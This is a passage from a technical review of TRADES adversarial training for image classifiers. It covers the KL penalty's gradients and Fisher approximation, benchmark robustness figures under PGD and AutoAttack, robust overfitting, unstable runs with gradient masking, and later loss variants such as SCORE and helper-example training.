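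By contrast, the adversarial training loss on this image is 2.13 whatever the clean score is, and its gradient always raises the attacked score towards the correct class. The network can still end up misclassifying the clean image, but only through updates computed from other images.

This mechanism should cause mistakes on clean training images, but there are few on CIFAR-10. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, natural accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images was 99.76% at β = 1, 99.78% at β = 3 and 98.93% at β = 6. On Restricted ImageNet it fell more clearly, from 97.39% to 95.74% and then 93.34%. Most mistakes on CIFAR-10 test images come from poor generalisation, as the gap between training and test accuracy showed. Lower confidence on training images may also contribute, but these figures can't separate the two effects.

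A very large β makes training favour stable predictions far more than accurate ones. When Helland and VanHoudnos set β to 10,000 on CIFAR-10, the network learned to classify every image as "ship", which gives a natural accuracy of 10%.

Changing β doesn't reach every good compromise between natural and robust accuracy. Picot and colleagues trained a linear classifier on two normally distributed classes in two dimensions, where they could calculate both accuracies exactly. The most accurate classifier had 78.4% natural and 18.3% robust accuracy, and the most robust one had 60.8% and 30.9%. As they varied β, TRADES produced many of the best classifiers between these two but missed a stretch of them, including the one with the highest average of the two accuracies.

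### Splitting the KL loss into two parts

Researchers later showed that the KL loss has the same gradients as the sum of two simpler losses. To see why, let $d_j = z_j - z'_j$ be the amount by which the attack lowers logit $j$, and let $\bar d$ be the average of these amounts, weighted by the clean probabilities. The softmax denominators cancel in the clean-side gradient, which becomes $p_j(d_j - \bar d)$. This is also the gradient of a weighted squared error,

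$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{j,k} p_j p_k \big[(z_j - z_k) - (z'_j - z'_k)\big]^2$$

if the weights $p_j p_k$ and the attacked logits count as constants. The attacked-side gradient, $q_j - p_j$, is that of an ordinary cross-entropy loss in which the clean probabilities replace the label, again as constants.

The squared error trains only the clean prediction, by pulling the gaps between its logits towards those on the attacked image. The cross-entropy trains only the attacked prediction, by pulling its probabilities towards the clean ones. Together, the two losses have the same gradients as KL, but their values differ from it. In the three-class example, the squared error is 0.234, the cross-entropy is 0.917 and the KL divergence is 0.296.

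The weights $p_j p_k$ also affect how much the clean prediction moves. When the network is very confident, one probability is close to 1 and every product of two different probabilities is close to zero, so the KL term barely moves the clean prediction. For example, with clean logits of (8, 0, 0) and attacked logits of (0, 1, 0), the KL gradient for the correct class is −0.787 on the attacked side and +0.006 on the clean side, so nearly all the movement is in the attacked prediction. The KL term therefore pulls clean predictions most strongly on images where the network is unsure.

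If training held the clean prediction constant in the KL term, the squared-error part would vanish and only the cross-entropy part would remain. The same happens when a network is trained with this loss to copy a fixed teacher network. Later loss functions adjust the two parts separately, and some networks trained with them reached higher robust accuracy than networks trained with TRADES.

### KL as a penalty on rapid change

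For a small perturbation δ, the KL divergence has a simple approximation. Its value and its gradient are both zero at δ = 0, so the leading term is quadratic:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big) \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top F_x\,\delta, \qquad F_x = \sum_k p_k\, g_k g_k^\top$$

Here $g_k$ is the gradient of $\log p_k(x)$ with respect to the pixel values, and $F_x$ is the Fisher information matrix. The approximation is half the average of $(g_k^\top\delta)^2$ over the classes, weighted by their probabilities. The divergence is large in directions where the log-probabilities change quickly.

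The approximation also shows how the attack starts. The gradient of the quadratic is $F_x\delta$, so the first step multiplies the random noise by the Fisher matrix. This amplifies the part of the noise that lies along sensitive directions, and later steps amplify it further.

Helland and VanHoudnos put the approximation into the TRADES loss and obtained a penalty proportional to $\beta\varepsilon^2$ and to the squared size of the network's Jacobian, the table of rates at which each class probability changes with each pixel value. When they approximated adversarial training in the same way, its extra term was proportional to $\varepsilon$ and to the size of the gradient of the loss for the correct label. In these approximations, TRADES limits how fast all the class probabilities change, while adversarial training limits only how fast the correct class's probability changes.

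They also proved that bounding the penalty throughout a region limits how fast the class probabilities can change there. They state the same result for the logits, but that can't hold in general, because adding the same rapidly changing number to every logit would leave the probabilities and the penalty unchanged.

The quadratic approximation may be inaccurate at a radius of 8/255. In the three-class example, the approximation in terms of the logits gives 0.234, about a fifth below the true 0.296, and the logits don't change at a constant rate as the pixels change. Helland and VanHoudnos also trained a network directly on an upper bound of the quadratic penalty, without running attacks. It was less robust and less accurate on clean images than a network trained with TRADES. The comparison is uneven because they used β = 1 for the first network and β = 6 for TRADES, but it gives no reason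 to think the approximation could replace the attack.

Picot and colleagues describe the same behaviour using the Fisher-Rao distance, which is the length of the shortest path between two probability distributions when the Fisher matrix defines length. For small changes, KL is about half the square of this distance, which is 0.314 in the example. The approximation fails when predictions are far apart, because the Fisher-Rao distance can't exceed π, so half its square is at most about 4.93, while KL has no upper limit.

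### Smoothness measured on CIFAR-10

Yang and colleagues measured how quickly trained networks change around test images. For each image $x$, they searched within the radius of 0.031 for the point $x'$ with the largest value of

$$\frac{\|f(x) - f(x')\|_1}{\|x - x'\|_\infty}$$

The numerator is the sum of the changes in all the network's outputs, and the denominator is the largest change in any pixel value. The average of this ratio over all the images is the empirical local Lipschitz constant. A lower value means a smoother network. The table includes gradient regularisation, which penalises the size of the loss gradient at clean images without training on attacked ones. Robust accuracy is the accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack.

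| Training | Local Lipschitz constant | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 425.71 | 93.81% | 0.00% |
| Gradient regularisation | 28.53 | 80.74% | 21.32% |
| Adversarial | 26.23 | 83.51% | 43.51% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 28.01 | 84.96% | 43.66% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 22.42 | 85.55% | 46.63% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.05 | 84.46% | 48.58% |

The constant falls as β rises, as the Fisher approximation predicts. At β = 6 the constant is 13.05, so an attacker who uses the full radius can change the outputs by about 0.4 in total. At β = 1 the attacker can change them by about 0.9.

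But smoothness alone doesn't make a network robust. Gradient regularisation gave almost the same Lipschitz constant as TRADES at β = 1 but less than half the robust accuracy. Robustness depends on how much the outputs change relative to the correct class's lead over the other classes, and a network can become smoother just by shrinking that lead. The KL term encourages this to some extent because it lowers confidence on clean images.

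The benefit of extra smoothness diminishes. On Restricted ImageNet, raising β from 3 to 6 roughly halved the local Lipschitz constant, from 396.67 to 200.90. Robust accuracy barely changed, from 82.28% to 82.13%, while natural accuracy fell from 90.75% to 88.92%. On CIFAR-10, natural accuracy was highest at β = 3, so a stronger penalty doesn't always reduce it.

### What each method pulls towards what

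Adversarial logit pairing, a method from 2018, also uses both the clean and the attacked image. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the method first runs an attack that raises the cross-entropy with the label, and then minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(x', y) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}(x, y) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\,\|z - z'\|_2$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy of the prediction with the label and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two images. The last term is the straight-line distance between the logits.

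| Method | What the attack raises | Clean prediction moves towards | Attacked prediction moves towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Cross-entropy with the label | No direct pull | The label |
| Logit pairing | Cross-entropy with the label | The label and the attacked logits | The label and the clean logits |
| TRADES | KL divergence from the clean prediction | The label and the attacked probabilities | The clean probabilities |

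TRADES is the only one of the three methods that never compares the prediction on the attacked image with the label. The label affects that prediction only through the clean prediction, which works well when the clean prediction is right. When the clean prediction is wrong, the attack searches for a point where the network gives a different answer, which may be correct. In that case, the KL term pulls the attacked prediction back towards the mistake and the clean prediction towards the correct answer. In the other two methods, the attack pushes the prediction away from the label, and training pulls it back towards the label whether or not the clean prediction was right.

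## How robust were the TRADES models, and did the figures survive stronger attacks?

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues reported that TRADES raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 47% to almost 57%. Stronger attacks later lowered both figures by about three points, which left the gap nearly unchanged. But much of the gap came from training settings unrelated to the TRADES loss, and in controlled comparisons it is only one or two points.

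### The 2019 results on CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues trained a 34-layer wide residual network with a perturbation radius of 0.031. They attacked it with 20 steps of PGD, using a step size of 0.003, and then with 1,000 steps.

| Training | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20 steps | Robust accuracy, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 87.30% | 47.04% | not reported |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% | 48.90% |
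| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 56.43% |

With β = 1, TRADES had higher natural and robust accuracy than adversarial training. With β = 6, its robust accuracy was 9.6 points higher than that of adversarial training, and its natural accuracy was 2.4 points lower. Running the same attack for fifty times as many steps lowered the robust accuracy of the TRADES models by only about 0.2 points.

Zhang and colleagues also tried two earlier penalties on the same dataset. One penalised the difference between the attacked prediction and the label, and gave 85.25% natural and 45.89% robust accuracy. The other penalised the gradient of the loss, and gave 95.34% natural but 0% robust accuracy.

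Some of the other attacks in the 2019 tests were too weak to be informative. Under the older C&W attack, robust accuracy was 84.03% at β = 1 and 81.24% at β = 6, whereas under PGD it was higher at β = 6. When an attack rarely succeeds, robust accuracy mostly reflects natural accuracy, which is higher at β = 1.

The same problem affects part of the evidence from transfer attacks, which compute a perturbation on one network and apply it to another. Under perturbations from an ordinary network, the TRADES network with β = 1 was 87.60% accurate and an adversarially trained one was 84.39% accurate. But each had lost only about one point, and the TRADES network was already about three points more accurate on unaltered images. Perturbations computed on each robust network and applied to the other did more damage, reducing the TRADES network's accuracy to 70.14% and the adversarially trained network's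 to 66.00%.

### What happens as β rises

Zhang and colleagues traced the trade-off by training ResNet-18, a smaller network, on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β. They did the same on MNIST with a small convolutional network and a radius of 0.1. The table gives eight of the ten values.

| β | CIFAR-10, natural | CIFAR-10, robust | MNIST, natural | MNIST, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
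| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 99.38% | 92.18% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 99.35% | 93.21% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 99.29% | 95.45% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 99.24% | 95.57% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 99.16% | 95.65% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

On CIFAR-10, raising β at first improves robust accuracy much more than it reduces natural accuracy, but later increases do not. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 adds 18.2 points of robust accuracy and lowers natural accuracy by 4.3 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds 6.0 points of robust accuracy and lowers natural accuracy by 5.3, and the last step, from 4 to 5, adds only 0.4 points of robust accuracy and lowers natural accuracy by 1.2. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as not very sensitive to β, which is fair for robust accuracy above β = 3, but natural accuracy keeps falling.

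MNIST hardly shows a trade-off. Natural accuracy falls by a quarter of a point over the whole range, while robust accuracy rises by 4.6 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the task is easier. The distance between classes doesn't explain the difference, at least as Yang and colleagues measured it, because the closest training images of different classes are about three and a half times 2ε apart in both datasets.

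### Handwritten digits and a competition

On MNIST at the larger radius of 0.3, TRADES and adversarial training were practically equal. With a bigger convolutional network and β = 6, TRADES had 99.48% natural accuracy and 96.07% robust accuracy under 40-step PGD. Adversarial training had 99.36% and 96.01%.

The NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge was a more independent test, because other teams designed the attacks. Entrants defended classifiers for Tiny ImageNet, which contains small photographs in 200 classes. Attackers could see only the predicted label. The organisers ran the five best entries from the attack track against each defence and recorded the smallest change to an image that made the defence fail. Zhang and colleagues' entry, a set of ResNet models trained with TRADES, came first among about 2,000 submissions. The mean ℓ2 distance needed to defeat it was 11.41% larger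 than for the runner-up.

This score measures how much an attacker has to change an image to make the model misclassify it. It doesn't translate into robust accuracy, which is the share of images the model still classifies correctly when attacked within a fixed radius. The score also compares complete entries, which differed in more than the training loss.

### The AutoAttack figure

When Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, they tested it on the released CIFAR-10 TRADES model with β = 6. The model's robust accuracy was 53.08%, 3.35 points below the 56.43% that Zhang and colleagues had found with 1,000 PGD steps. The model of Mądry and colleagues lost 3.00 points, so TRADES's lead over it shrank only from 9.4 points to 9.0.

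The results of the four separate attacks show where the drop came from:

| Attack | Robust accuracy of the TRADES model |
|---|---|
| PGD with adaptive steps, cross-entropy | 55.28% |
| PGD with adaptive steps, logit differences | 53.10% |
| FAB | 53.45% |
| Square Attack | 59.43% |

Most of the drop comes from changing the loss that the attacker maximises. In this version of AutoAttack, the logit-difference attack targets each of the nine wrong classes in turn, and by itself it comes within 0.02 points of the full ensemble's result. Square Attack, the only one of the four attacks that uses no gradients, is the weakest, so there is no sign of gradient masking in this model.

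On MNIST, AutoAttack separated two methods that PGD had not. The TRADES model's robust accuracy fell from 95.60% to 92.83%, while that of a model from Mądry and colleagues fell from 89.62% to 88.50%. Zhang and colleagues had compared TRADES with a different adversarially trained network, which reached 96.01% under PGD, so the four-point gap under AutoAttack doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. The strongest attack on both models was Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. This suggests that the models' gradients were somewhat misleading.

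RobustBench lists the CIFAR-10 model with the same 53.08% robust accuracy. The model ranks 64th of 76 in one version of the list, which Croce and colleagues distribute with their software, and the top model there has 73.71%. Some of the higher-ranked models also used TRADES. One of them, which Carmon and colleagues trained with 500,000 extra unlabelled images, has 59.53%.

### Robust overfitting

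The attacks confirmed that the released TRADES model was more robust than the released model of Mądry and colleagues, but not that the TRADES loss was the reason. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found another explanation. Ordinary networks usually keep improving on test images, or at least don't get worse, when training continues for a long time. But the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks on test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, and then declines, even though the robust loss on the training images keeps falling. Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting.

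During adversarial training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% and ended at 48.6%. It also declined on SVHN, on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and on ImageNet, where it fell from 37.3% to 14.5% at a radius of 4/255.

TRADES also overfits. When Rice and colleagues ran the released code on a longer schedule, robust accuracy peaked at 55.9% and then fell to 49.4% by the end. The high figure from 2019 therefore depended on stopping training at the right time. Zhang and colleagues reported training for 100 passes through the training set, but Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) found in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* that the code cuts the learning rate at pass 75 and stops at pass 76. Mądry and colleagues had trained for 200 passes without stopping early.

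Rice and colleagues then used early stopping for adversarial training too. They trained a 28-layer wide network and kept the version with the highest robust accuracy. Under the 20-step attack from the TRADES paper, it reached 57.7%, compared with the 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. Under a slightly stronger PGD attack, adversarial training reached 56.8% and TRADES 55.0%. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone could match the gains of virtually all recent improvements on adversarial training.

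They chose the stopping point by looking at the test images, which can inflate the result. To check this, they trained a smaller network, held out 1,000 training images, and stopped when robust accuracy on those was highest. Robust test accuracy was 53.1%, almost the same as the 53.3% from choosing on the test images. They also tried stronger penalties on the weights and several ways of altering the training images, but none did better than early stopping alone. Only extra unlabelled images, combined with early stopping, gave a clear improvement.

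### Was the comparison fair to TRADES?

Pang and colleagues found a different flaw in the comparison. Both TRADES and the original adversarial training set weight decay, the strength of the penalty on large weights, to 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005. This difference hardly affects natural accuracy but has a large effect on robust accuracy. Pang and colleagues trained the same 34-layer wide network with both methods and both values, stopped training early, and tested the networks with AutoAttack at 8/255.

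| Weight decay | Training | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | Adversarial | 86.14% | 48.72% |
| 0.0002 | TRADES | 84.50% | 50.94% |
| 0.0005 | Adversarial | 86.07% | 52.19% |
| 0.0005 | TRADES | 84.04% | 53.83% |

Adversarial training with the larger weight decay has higher robust accuracy than TRADES with the smaller one, 52.19% to 50.94%, and this is essentially the comparison that Rice and colleagues made. When both methods use the same weight decay, TRADES leads by 2.2 points at the smaller value and 1.6 points at the larger one, but its natural accuracy is lower by 1.6 and 2.0 points respectively. On a network twice as wide, with the larger weight decay, TRADES leads by only 1.0 point in robust accuracy.

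These figures also help to explain the original nine-point gap under AutoAttack. Mądry and colleagues' model had 44.04% accuracy. Pang and colleagues' version, with the same weight decay but with early stopping, had 48.72%, so early stopping probably accounts for about half the gap. The comparison isn't exact because other details of training differed. The released TRADES model, at 53.08%, was also a little better than a typical run. When Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with its original settings and radius, they got 51.85%.

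In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) compared the methods under the same conditions and measured how much the results varied between runs. They used a 28-layer wide network, a weight decay of 0.0005 for both methods, and a separate set of validation images to decide when to stop training. Their test combined two attacks from AutoAttack with a third that targets each wrong class. The extra images came from the unlabelled collection that Carmon and colleagues had used.

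| Training | Extra images | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | none | 84.85% | 50.80% |
| TRADES | none | 82.74% | 51.91% |
| Adversarial | 500,000 | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| TRADES | 500,000 | 88.36% | 59.45% |

TRADES leads by 1.1 points of robust accuracy without the extra images and 1.0 point with them. Gowal and colleagues trained the adversarial baseline ten times, and its robust accuracy varied by only about 0.25 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. They say the result contradicts Rice and colleagues. It shows that early stopping doesn't make the two losses equivalent, but the remaining difference is small, and TRADES loses more than two points of natural accuracy in both settings. Without extra images, averaging the network's weights over training improved robustness as much as switching to TRADES did.

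### Runs that fool PGD

The released model shows no sign of gradient masking, but some other networks trained with TRADES do. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 several times with β = 3, changing only the random seed, and some of the runs showed signs of gradient masking.

| Run | Natural accuracy | 10-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
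|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The unstable network is about half as robust as the regular one, although it looks better in every way when judged by PGD. Square Attack lowers its accuracy far more than PGD does, which suggests gradient masking. Using PGD accuracy to choose when to stop training, as Li and colleagues did, makes the problem worse because it favours points in training when PGD is failing.

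Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. The table shows how many of ten CIFAR-100 runs were unstable at a learning rate of 0.1.

| β | Batch of 128 images | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 also helped at β = 3 with batches of 128, where the number of unstable runs fell from ten to none, but it made no difference at β = 1. The usual practice of lowering the rate during training didn't solve the problem at β = 1 either. All three runs that did this were unstable, averaging 28.8% accuracy under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

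The problem is much rarer on CIFAR-10. With batches of 256, one of six runs was unstable at β = 1 and none at β = 3 or 6. The 2019 result for β = 6 is therefore fairly reliable, and Croce and Hein confirmed it with AutoAttack. The result for β = 1 is less certain because they did not test that model. This matters because TRADES appeared to beat adversarial training on both natural and robust accuracy at β = 1.

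Li and colleagues attribute the instability to the attack that TRADES uses in training, which raises the KL divergence without regard to the label. A network can lower the divergence by becoming truly stable, or by making its loss so uneven that the attack fails to find the perturbations that would raise the divergence. In the unstable run they examined most closely, accuracy on attacked training images briefly exceeded accuracy on clean ones, so the attack was making the images easier to classify. When the instability began, the gradient of the KL term also spiked, while that of the cross-entropy term stayed steady. This evidence fits their explanation, but it comes mainly from a single run and doesn't rule out other causes.

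To detect the problem during training, they used a measure called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). If $x^k$ is the image after $k$ steps of the attack, then

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\langle\, x + \delta - x^k,\; \nabla_x L(x^k) \,\big\rangle$$

This estimates how much further the loss could rise within the permitted region if the gradient at $x^k$ stayed the same throughout it. A value near zero normally means that the attack has converged, and a large value means that it stopped before converging. The measure is also zero when the gradient itself is zero, so it would miss masking caused by vanishing gradients.

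Some unstable runs recovered by themselves. In one, natural accuracy on the training images dipped slightly, the FOSC value dropped almost to zero, and training continued normally. Li and colleagues think a difficult batch caused a large weight update, which moved the network out of the uneven region. To imitate this recovery, they compute the FOSC after every pass through the training set and, if it exceeds a threshold, add random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next pass. They also never select a network whose FOSC is above the threshold.

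On the seeds that had produced unstable runs, the remedy raised average AutoAttack accuracy from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as in regular runs. Natural accuracy was 52.9%, half a point lower than in regular runs. Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should not fully trust TRADES as a baseline for problems with several classes unless they use such a remedy. This conclusion is stronger than their own counts support, since at β = 6 only one run in ten was unstable even in the worst setting. Testing with AutoAttack also reveals the unstable runs, though only after training is over.

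### TRADES as a baseline in 2026

Researchers still use TRADES as a baseline. Teymourian and colleagues treat it and multi-step adversarial training as an upper bound on what faster methods can achieve. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) retrained both methods on three datasets with two networks, the small ResNet-18 and a 28-layer wide network. Each figure below is an average of three runs, and robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack.

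| Dataset and network | Adversarial, natural | TRADES, natural | Adversarial, robust | TRADES, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small | 82.92% | 79.67% | 46.74% | 47.62% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 87.49% | 85.35% | 50.96% | 51.88% |
| CIFAR-100, small | 56.56% | 55.39% | 25.02% | 24.51% |
| CIFAR-100, wide | 59.95% | 59.51% | 27.27% | 27.71% |
| Tiny ImageNet, small | 46.32% | 46.75% | 17.07% | 16.60% |
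| Tiny ImageNet, wide | 47.79% | 51.14% | 20.00% | 20.02% |

On CIFAR-10, TRADES gains about 0.9 points of robust accuracy and loses two to three points of natural accuracy, which is close to what Gowal and colleagues found six years earlier. On the two harder datasets, neither method is consistently more robust, and their robust accuracy differs by at most about half a point. With the wide network on Tiny ImageNet, however, TRADES is 3.4 points more accurate on unaltered images and equally robust.

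On CIFAR-10, the remaining lead of TRADES over adversarial training in robust accuracy may only reflect a different balance between natural and robust accuracy. In the 2019 sweep, lowering β from 4 to 2 raised natural accuracy by 2.3 points and reduced robust accuracy by 2.0 points. If the same rate applied in the later comparisons, a TRADES network tuned to match the natural accuracy of adversarial training would lose most or all of its lead. This estimate is rough because the sweep used a smaller network and a weaker attack. A direct test would vary β until the two methods had the same natural accuracy, then compare them under AutoAttack.

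## Which changes to the loss raise both accuracies?

Lowering β in TRADES raises natural accuracy and lowers robust accuracy, so a new loss is an improvement only if it raises one without lowering the other. Several successors to TRADES do this on CIFAR-10. Most add two to four points of natural accuracy and leave robust accuracy roughly unchanged. They are designed to fix different supposed flaws in the KL penalty. The robust accuracies below are measured with AutoAttack at a radius of about 8/255, unless another attack is named.

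### Constant predictions where the true probabilities change

The KL penalty is zero only if the network gives the same probabilities everywhere within ε of an image. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* that this is too strict. They think the most probable class should stay the same within ε, but that its probability may change.

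They found the same fault in adversarial training. Let $p_d(x)$ be the true class probabilities at $x$ and $p_\theta(x)$ the network's. Ordinary training on unlimited data minimises the average of $\mathrm{KL}(p_d(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x))$, which is lowest when the network matches the true probabilities. The robust version is

$$\mathbb{E}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\big)$$

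The robust loss compares the network's output at the altered input with the true label probabilities at the original input. Suppose only two inputs occur, equally often and within ε of each other, and the label is positive 90% of the time at one and 60% at the other. The robust loss is lowest when the network gives a probability of 75% at both, so a network that gave the true probabilities would have a higher loss.

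Pang and colleagues therefore proposed the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), which replaces $p_d(x)$ with $p_d(x')$. SCORE is zero when the network matches the true probabilities everywhere. In a one-dimensional test with 60,000 examples, a small network trained on SCORE came close to the true probabilities, while one trained on the usual robust loss did not.

For photographs, nobody knows the true probabilities at altered images, so SCORE is impossible to compute directly. But if $D$ is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, then

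$$D\big(p_d(x'), p_\theta(x')\big) \le D\big(p_d(x), p_\theta(x')\big) + D\big(p_d(x), p_d(x')\big)$$

The first term on the right is the usual robust loss, measured with $D$, and the second depends only on the data. Taking the worst case and averaging shows that SCORE is at most the robust loss plus a constant $C$, so lowering the robust loss lowers an upper bound on SCORE. This argument doesn't apply to KL, which doesn't obey the triangle inequality.

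Plain distances trained poorly in practice, and Pang and colleagues used the squared straight-line distance instead, for which a weaker bound holds. With $e_y$ for the label written as a probability distribution, the TRADES loss becomes

$$\|e_y - p(x)\|_2^2 + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\|p(x) - p(x')\|_2^2$$

They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 five times with each loss. In the clipped version, they also limited how large the loss could get.

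| Training | Loss | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | KL | 82.46% | 48.39% |
| Adversarial | Squared error | 82.13% | 49.41% |
| Adversarial | Squared error, clipped | 82.80% | 49.63% |
| TRADES | KL | 81.47% | 49.14% |
| TRADES | Squared error | 83.50% | 49.44% |
| TRADES | Squared error, clipped | 83.75% | 49.57% |

For TRADES, the two-point gain in natural accuracy is far larger than the variation between runs, but the 0.3-point gain in robust accuracy is not. Squared error also used a lower learning rate than KL (0.05 against 0.1). In a preliminary test with adversarial training at 0.1, squared error gave lower natural accuracy than KL (80.59% against 82.74%) but higher accuracy under PGD. At 0.05, squared error was better on both measures. Part of the benefit may therefore be that squared error tolerates a lower learning rate.

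A likely reason squared error works is that it limits the penalty on each image. The squared error between two probability distributions can't exceed 2, whereas KL has no upper limit, so a few images with very different predictions can dominate the KL penalty. The bounds don't explain why squared error works, because they hold at least as well for the plain distances, which did worse than KL.

Picot and colleagues tried another bounded penalty, the square of the Fisher-Rao distance, which for two predictions $p$ and $q$ is

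$$d(p,q) = 2\arccos\sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}$$

In the two-dimensional example, varying the weight on this penalty produced all the best classifiers, including those that TRADES missed. On CIFAR-10, with a 34-layer wide network and matched settings, the penalty raised natural accuracy from 85.84% to 85.98% and robust accuracy from 50.47% to 51.45%. The official TRADES code gave 84.79% and 52.12% in the same paper, so the new penalty improved both accuracies only against the less robust TRADES baseline. On CIFAR-100, also with matched settings, natural accuracy rose from 59.62% to 61.03% and robust accuracy from 25.89% to 26.42%.

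### Does SCORE remove the trade-off or redefine it?

The answer depends on whether the most probable class changes within ε of an image. If it does, as in the striped example, the Bayes classifier has the lowest SCORE, but an attacker can still defeat it under the fixed-radius test. In that case, SCORE removes the trade-off by counting fewer changes of prediction as mistakes, much as Suggala and colleagues' definition did.

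Pang and colleagues assume that the class doesn't change, so both definitions count the same mistakes and they can keep the usual test. But under this assumption the older losses don't force a trade-off either, at least with two classes and an unrestricted network. Suppose that wherever positive is the more probable class, its true probability is at least some $c$ above 1/2. The regions within ε of these images don't overlap those of the negative images. If the network gives the positive class a probability below $c$ anywhere in these regions, raising it to $c$ can't increase the adversarial training loss or the TRADES loss. Both losses therefore have a minimum at which every prediction is correct. In the example with two inputs, "positive" is the right answer for both even though 75% is the wrong probability.

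The usual losses thus distort a network's confidence but don't by themselves make the ideal network less accurate. The gains from squared error must therefore come from how real networks learn from limited data. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a trade-off remains when training data are limited.

They also used SCORE to explain robust overfitting. The triangle inequality implies that SCORE is at least the difference between the robust loss and $C$, so pushing the robust loss far below $C$ must eventually raise SCORE. In a one-dimensional test, $C$ was about 0.12, and SCORE began to rise when the robust loss fell to that value. For photographs, $C$ is unknown. If nearly all labels are certain throughout the permitted region, $C$ is close to zero and the explanation predicts little overfitting.

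With a million generated training images, squared error appeared to help more. An earlier 28-layer wide network had 85.97% natural and 60.73% robust accuracy, and the version with squared error and β = 4 had 88.10% and 61.51%. Much of this gain may come from the choice of β. In a separate sweep with squared error, lowering β from 6 to 3 raised natural accuracy from 86.64% to 88.60% and barely changed robust accuracy, which went from 60.78% to 60.89%. A fair test of squared error would need the same sweep with KL.

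### Boundaries too far from the images

TRADES pushes the decision boundary away from each image but sets no limit on how far. *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off* (Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2022) found that adversarial training moves the boundary further than necessary in some directions, which reduces natural accuracy. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) reports the same excess and describes it as a partial cause of the trade-off.

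Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's remedy is to train on additional images with deliberately wrong labels, called helper examples. If the attack changes an image $x$ to $x + \delta$, the helper example is $x + 2\delta$, as *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) sets out. Its label $\tilde y$ is the class that a naturally trained network gives to the attacked image. With a weight γ on the new term, the loss is

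$$-\log p_y(x) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big) - \gamma \log p_{\tilde y}(x + 2\delta)$$

Suppose an attack raises a pixel value from 120 to 128, and the helper example raises it to 136. The KL term trains the network to keep its prediction when the pixel is at 128, and the new term trains it to change its prediction by the time the pixel reaches 136. Together, the two terms favour a decision boundary between ε and 2ε from the image in the direction of the attack.

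Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's code page, *Helper-based Adversarial Training*, reports 84.90% natural and 49.08% robust accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without extra data. Natural accuracy is 3.4 points higher than in Pang and colleagues' TRADES results for the same network, and robust accuracy is the same, though the two teams used different training settings. On SVHN, both accuracies rose. *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* (Levi and Kontorovich, 2024) lists 92.06% natural and 52.06% robust accuracy for helper examples, against 90.35% and 49.50% for TRADES.

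The method may reduce robustness that the benchmark doesn't measure. The network learns to misclassify images changed by 16/255, which people would usually still recognise. Tests at 8/255 can't detect this, but an attacker who makes larger changes could exploit it.

### Targets from a naturally trained network

Another way to keep the boundary from moving too far is to copy the one that natural training finds. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, trained two networks together. A natural network sees only unaltered images and their labels, while a robust network sees only attacked images and learns to reproduce the natural network's logits. Up to a constant factor, the loss is

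$$\|z_{\text{rob}}(x') - z_{\text{nat}}(x)\|_2^2 - \log p_{\text{nat},y}(x)$$

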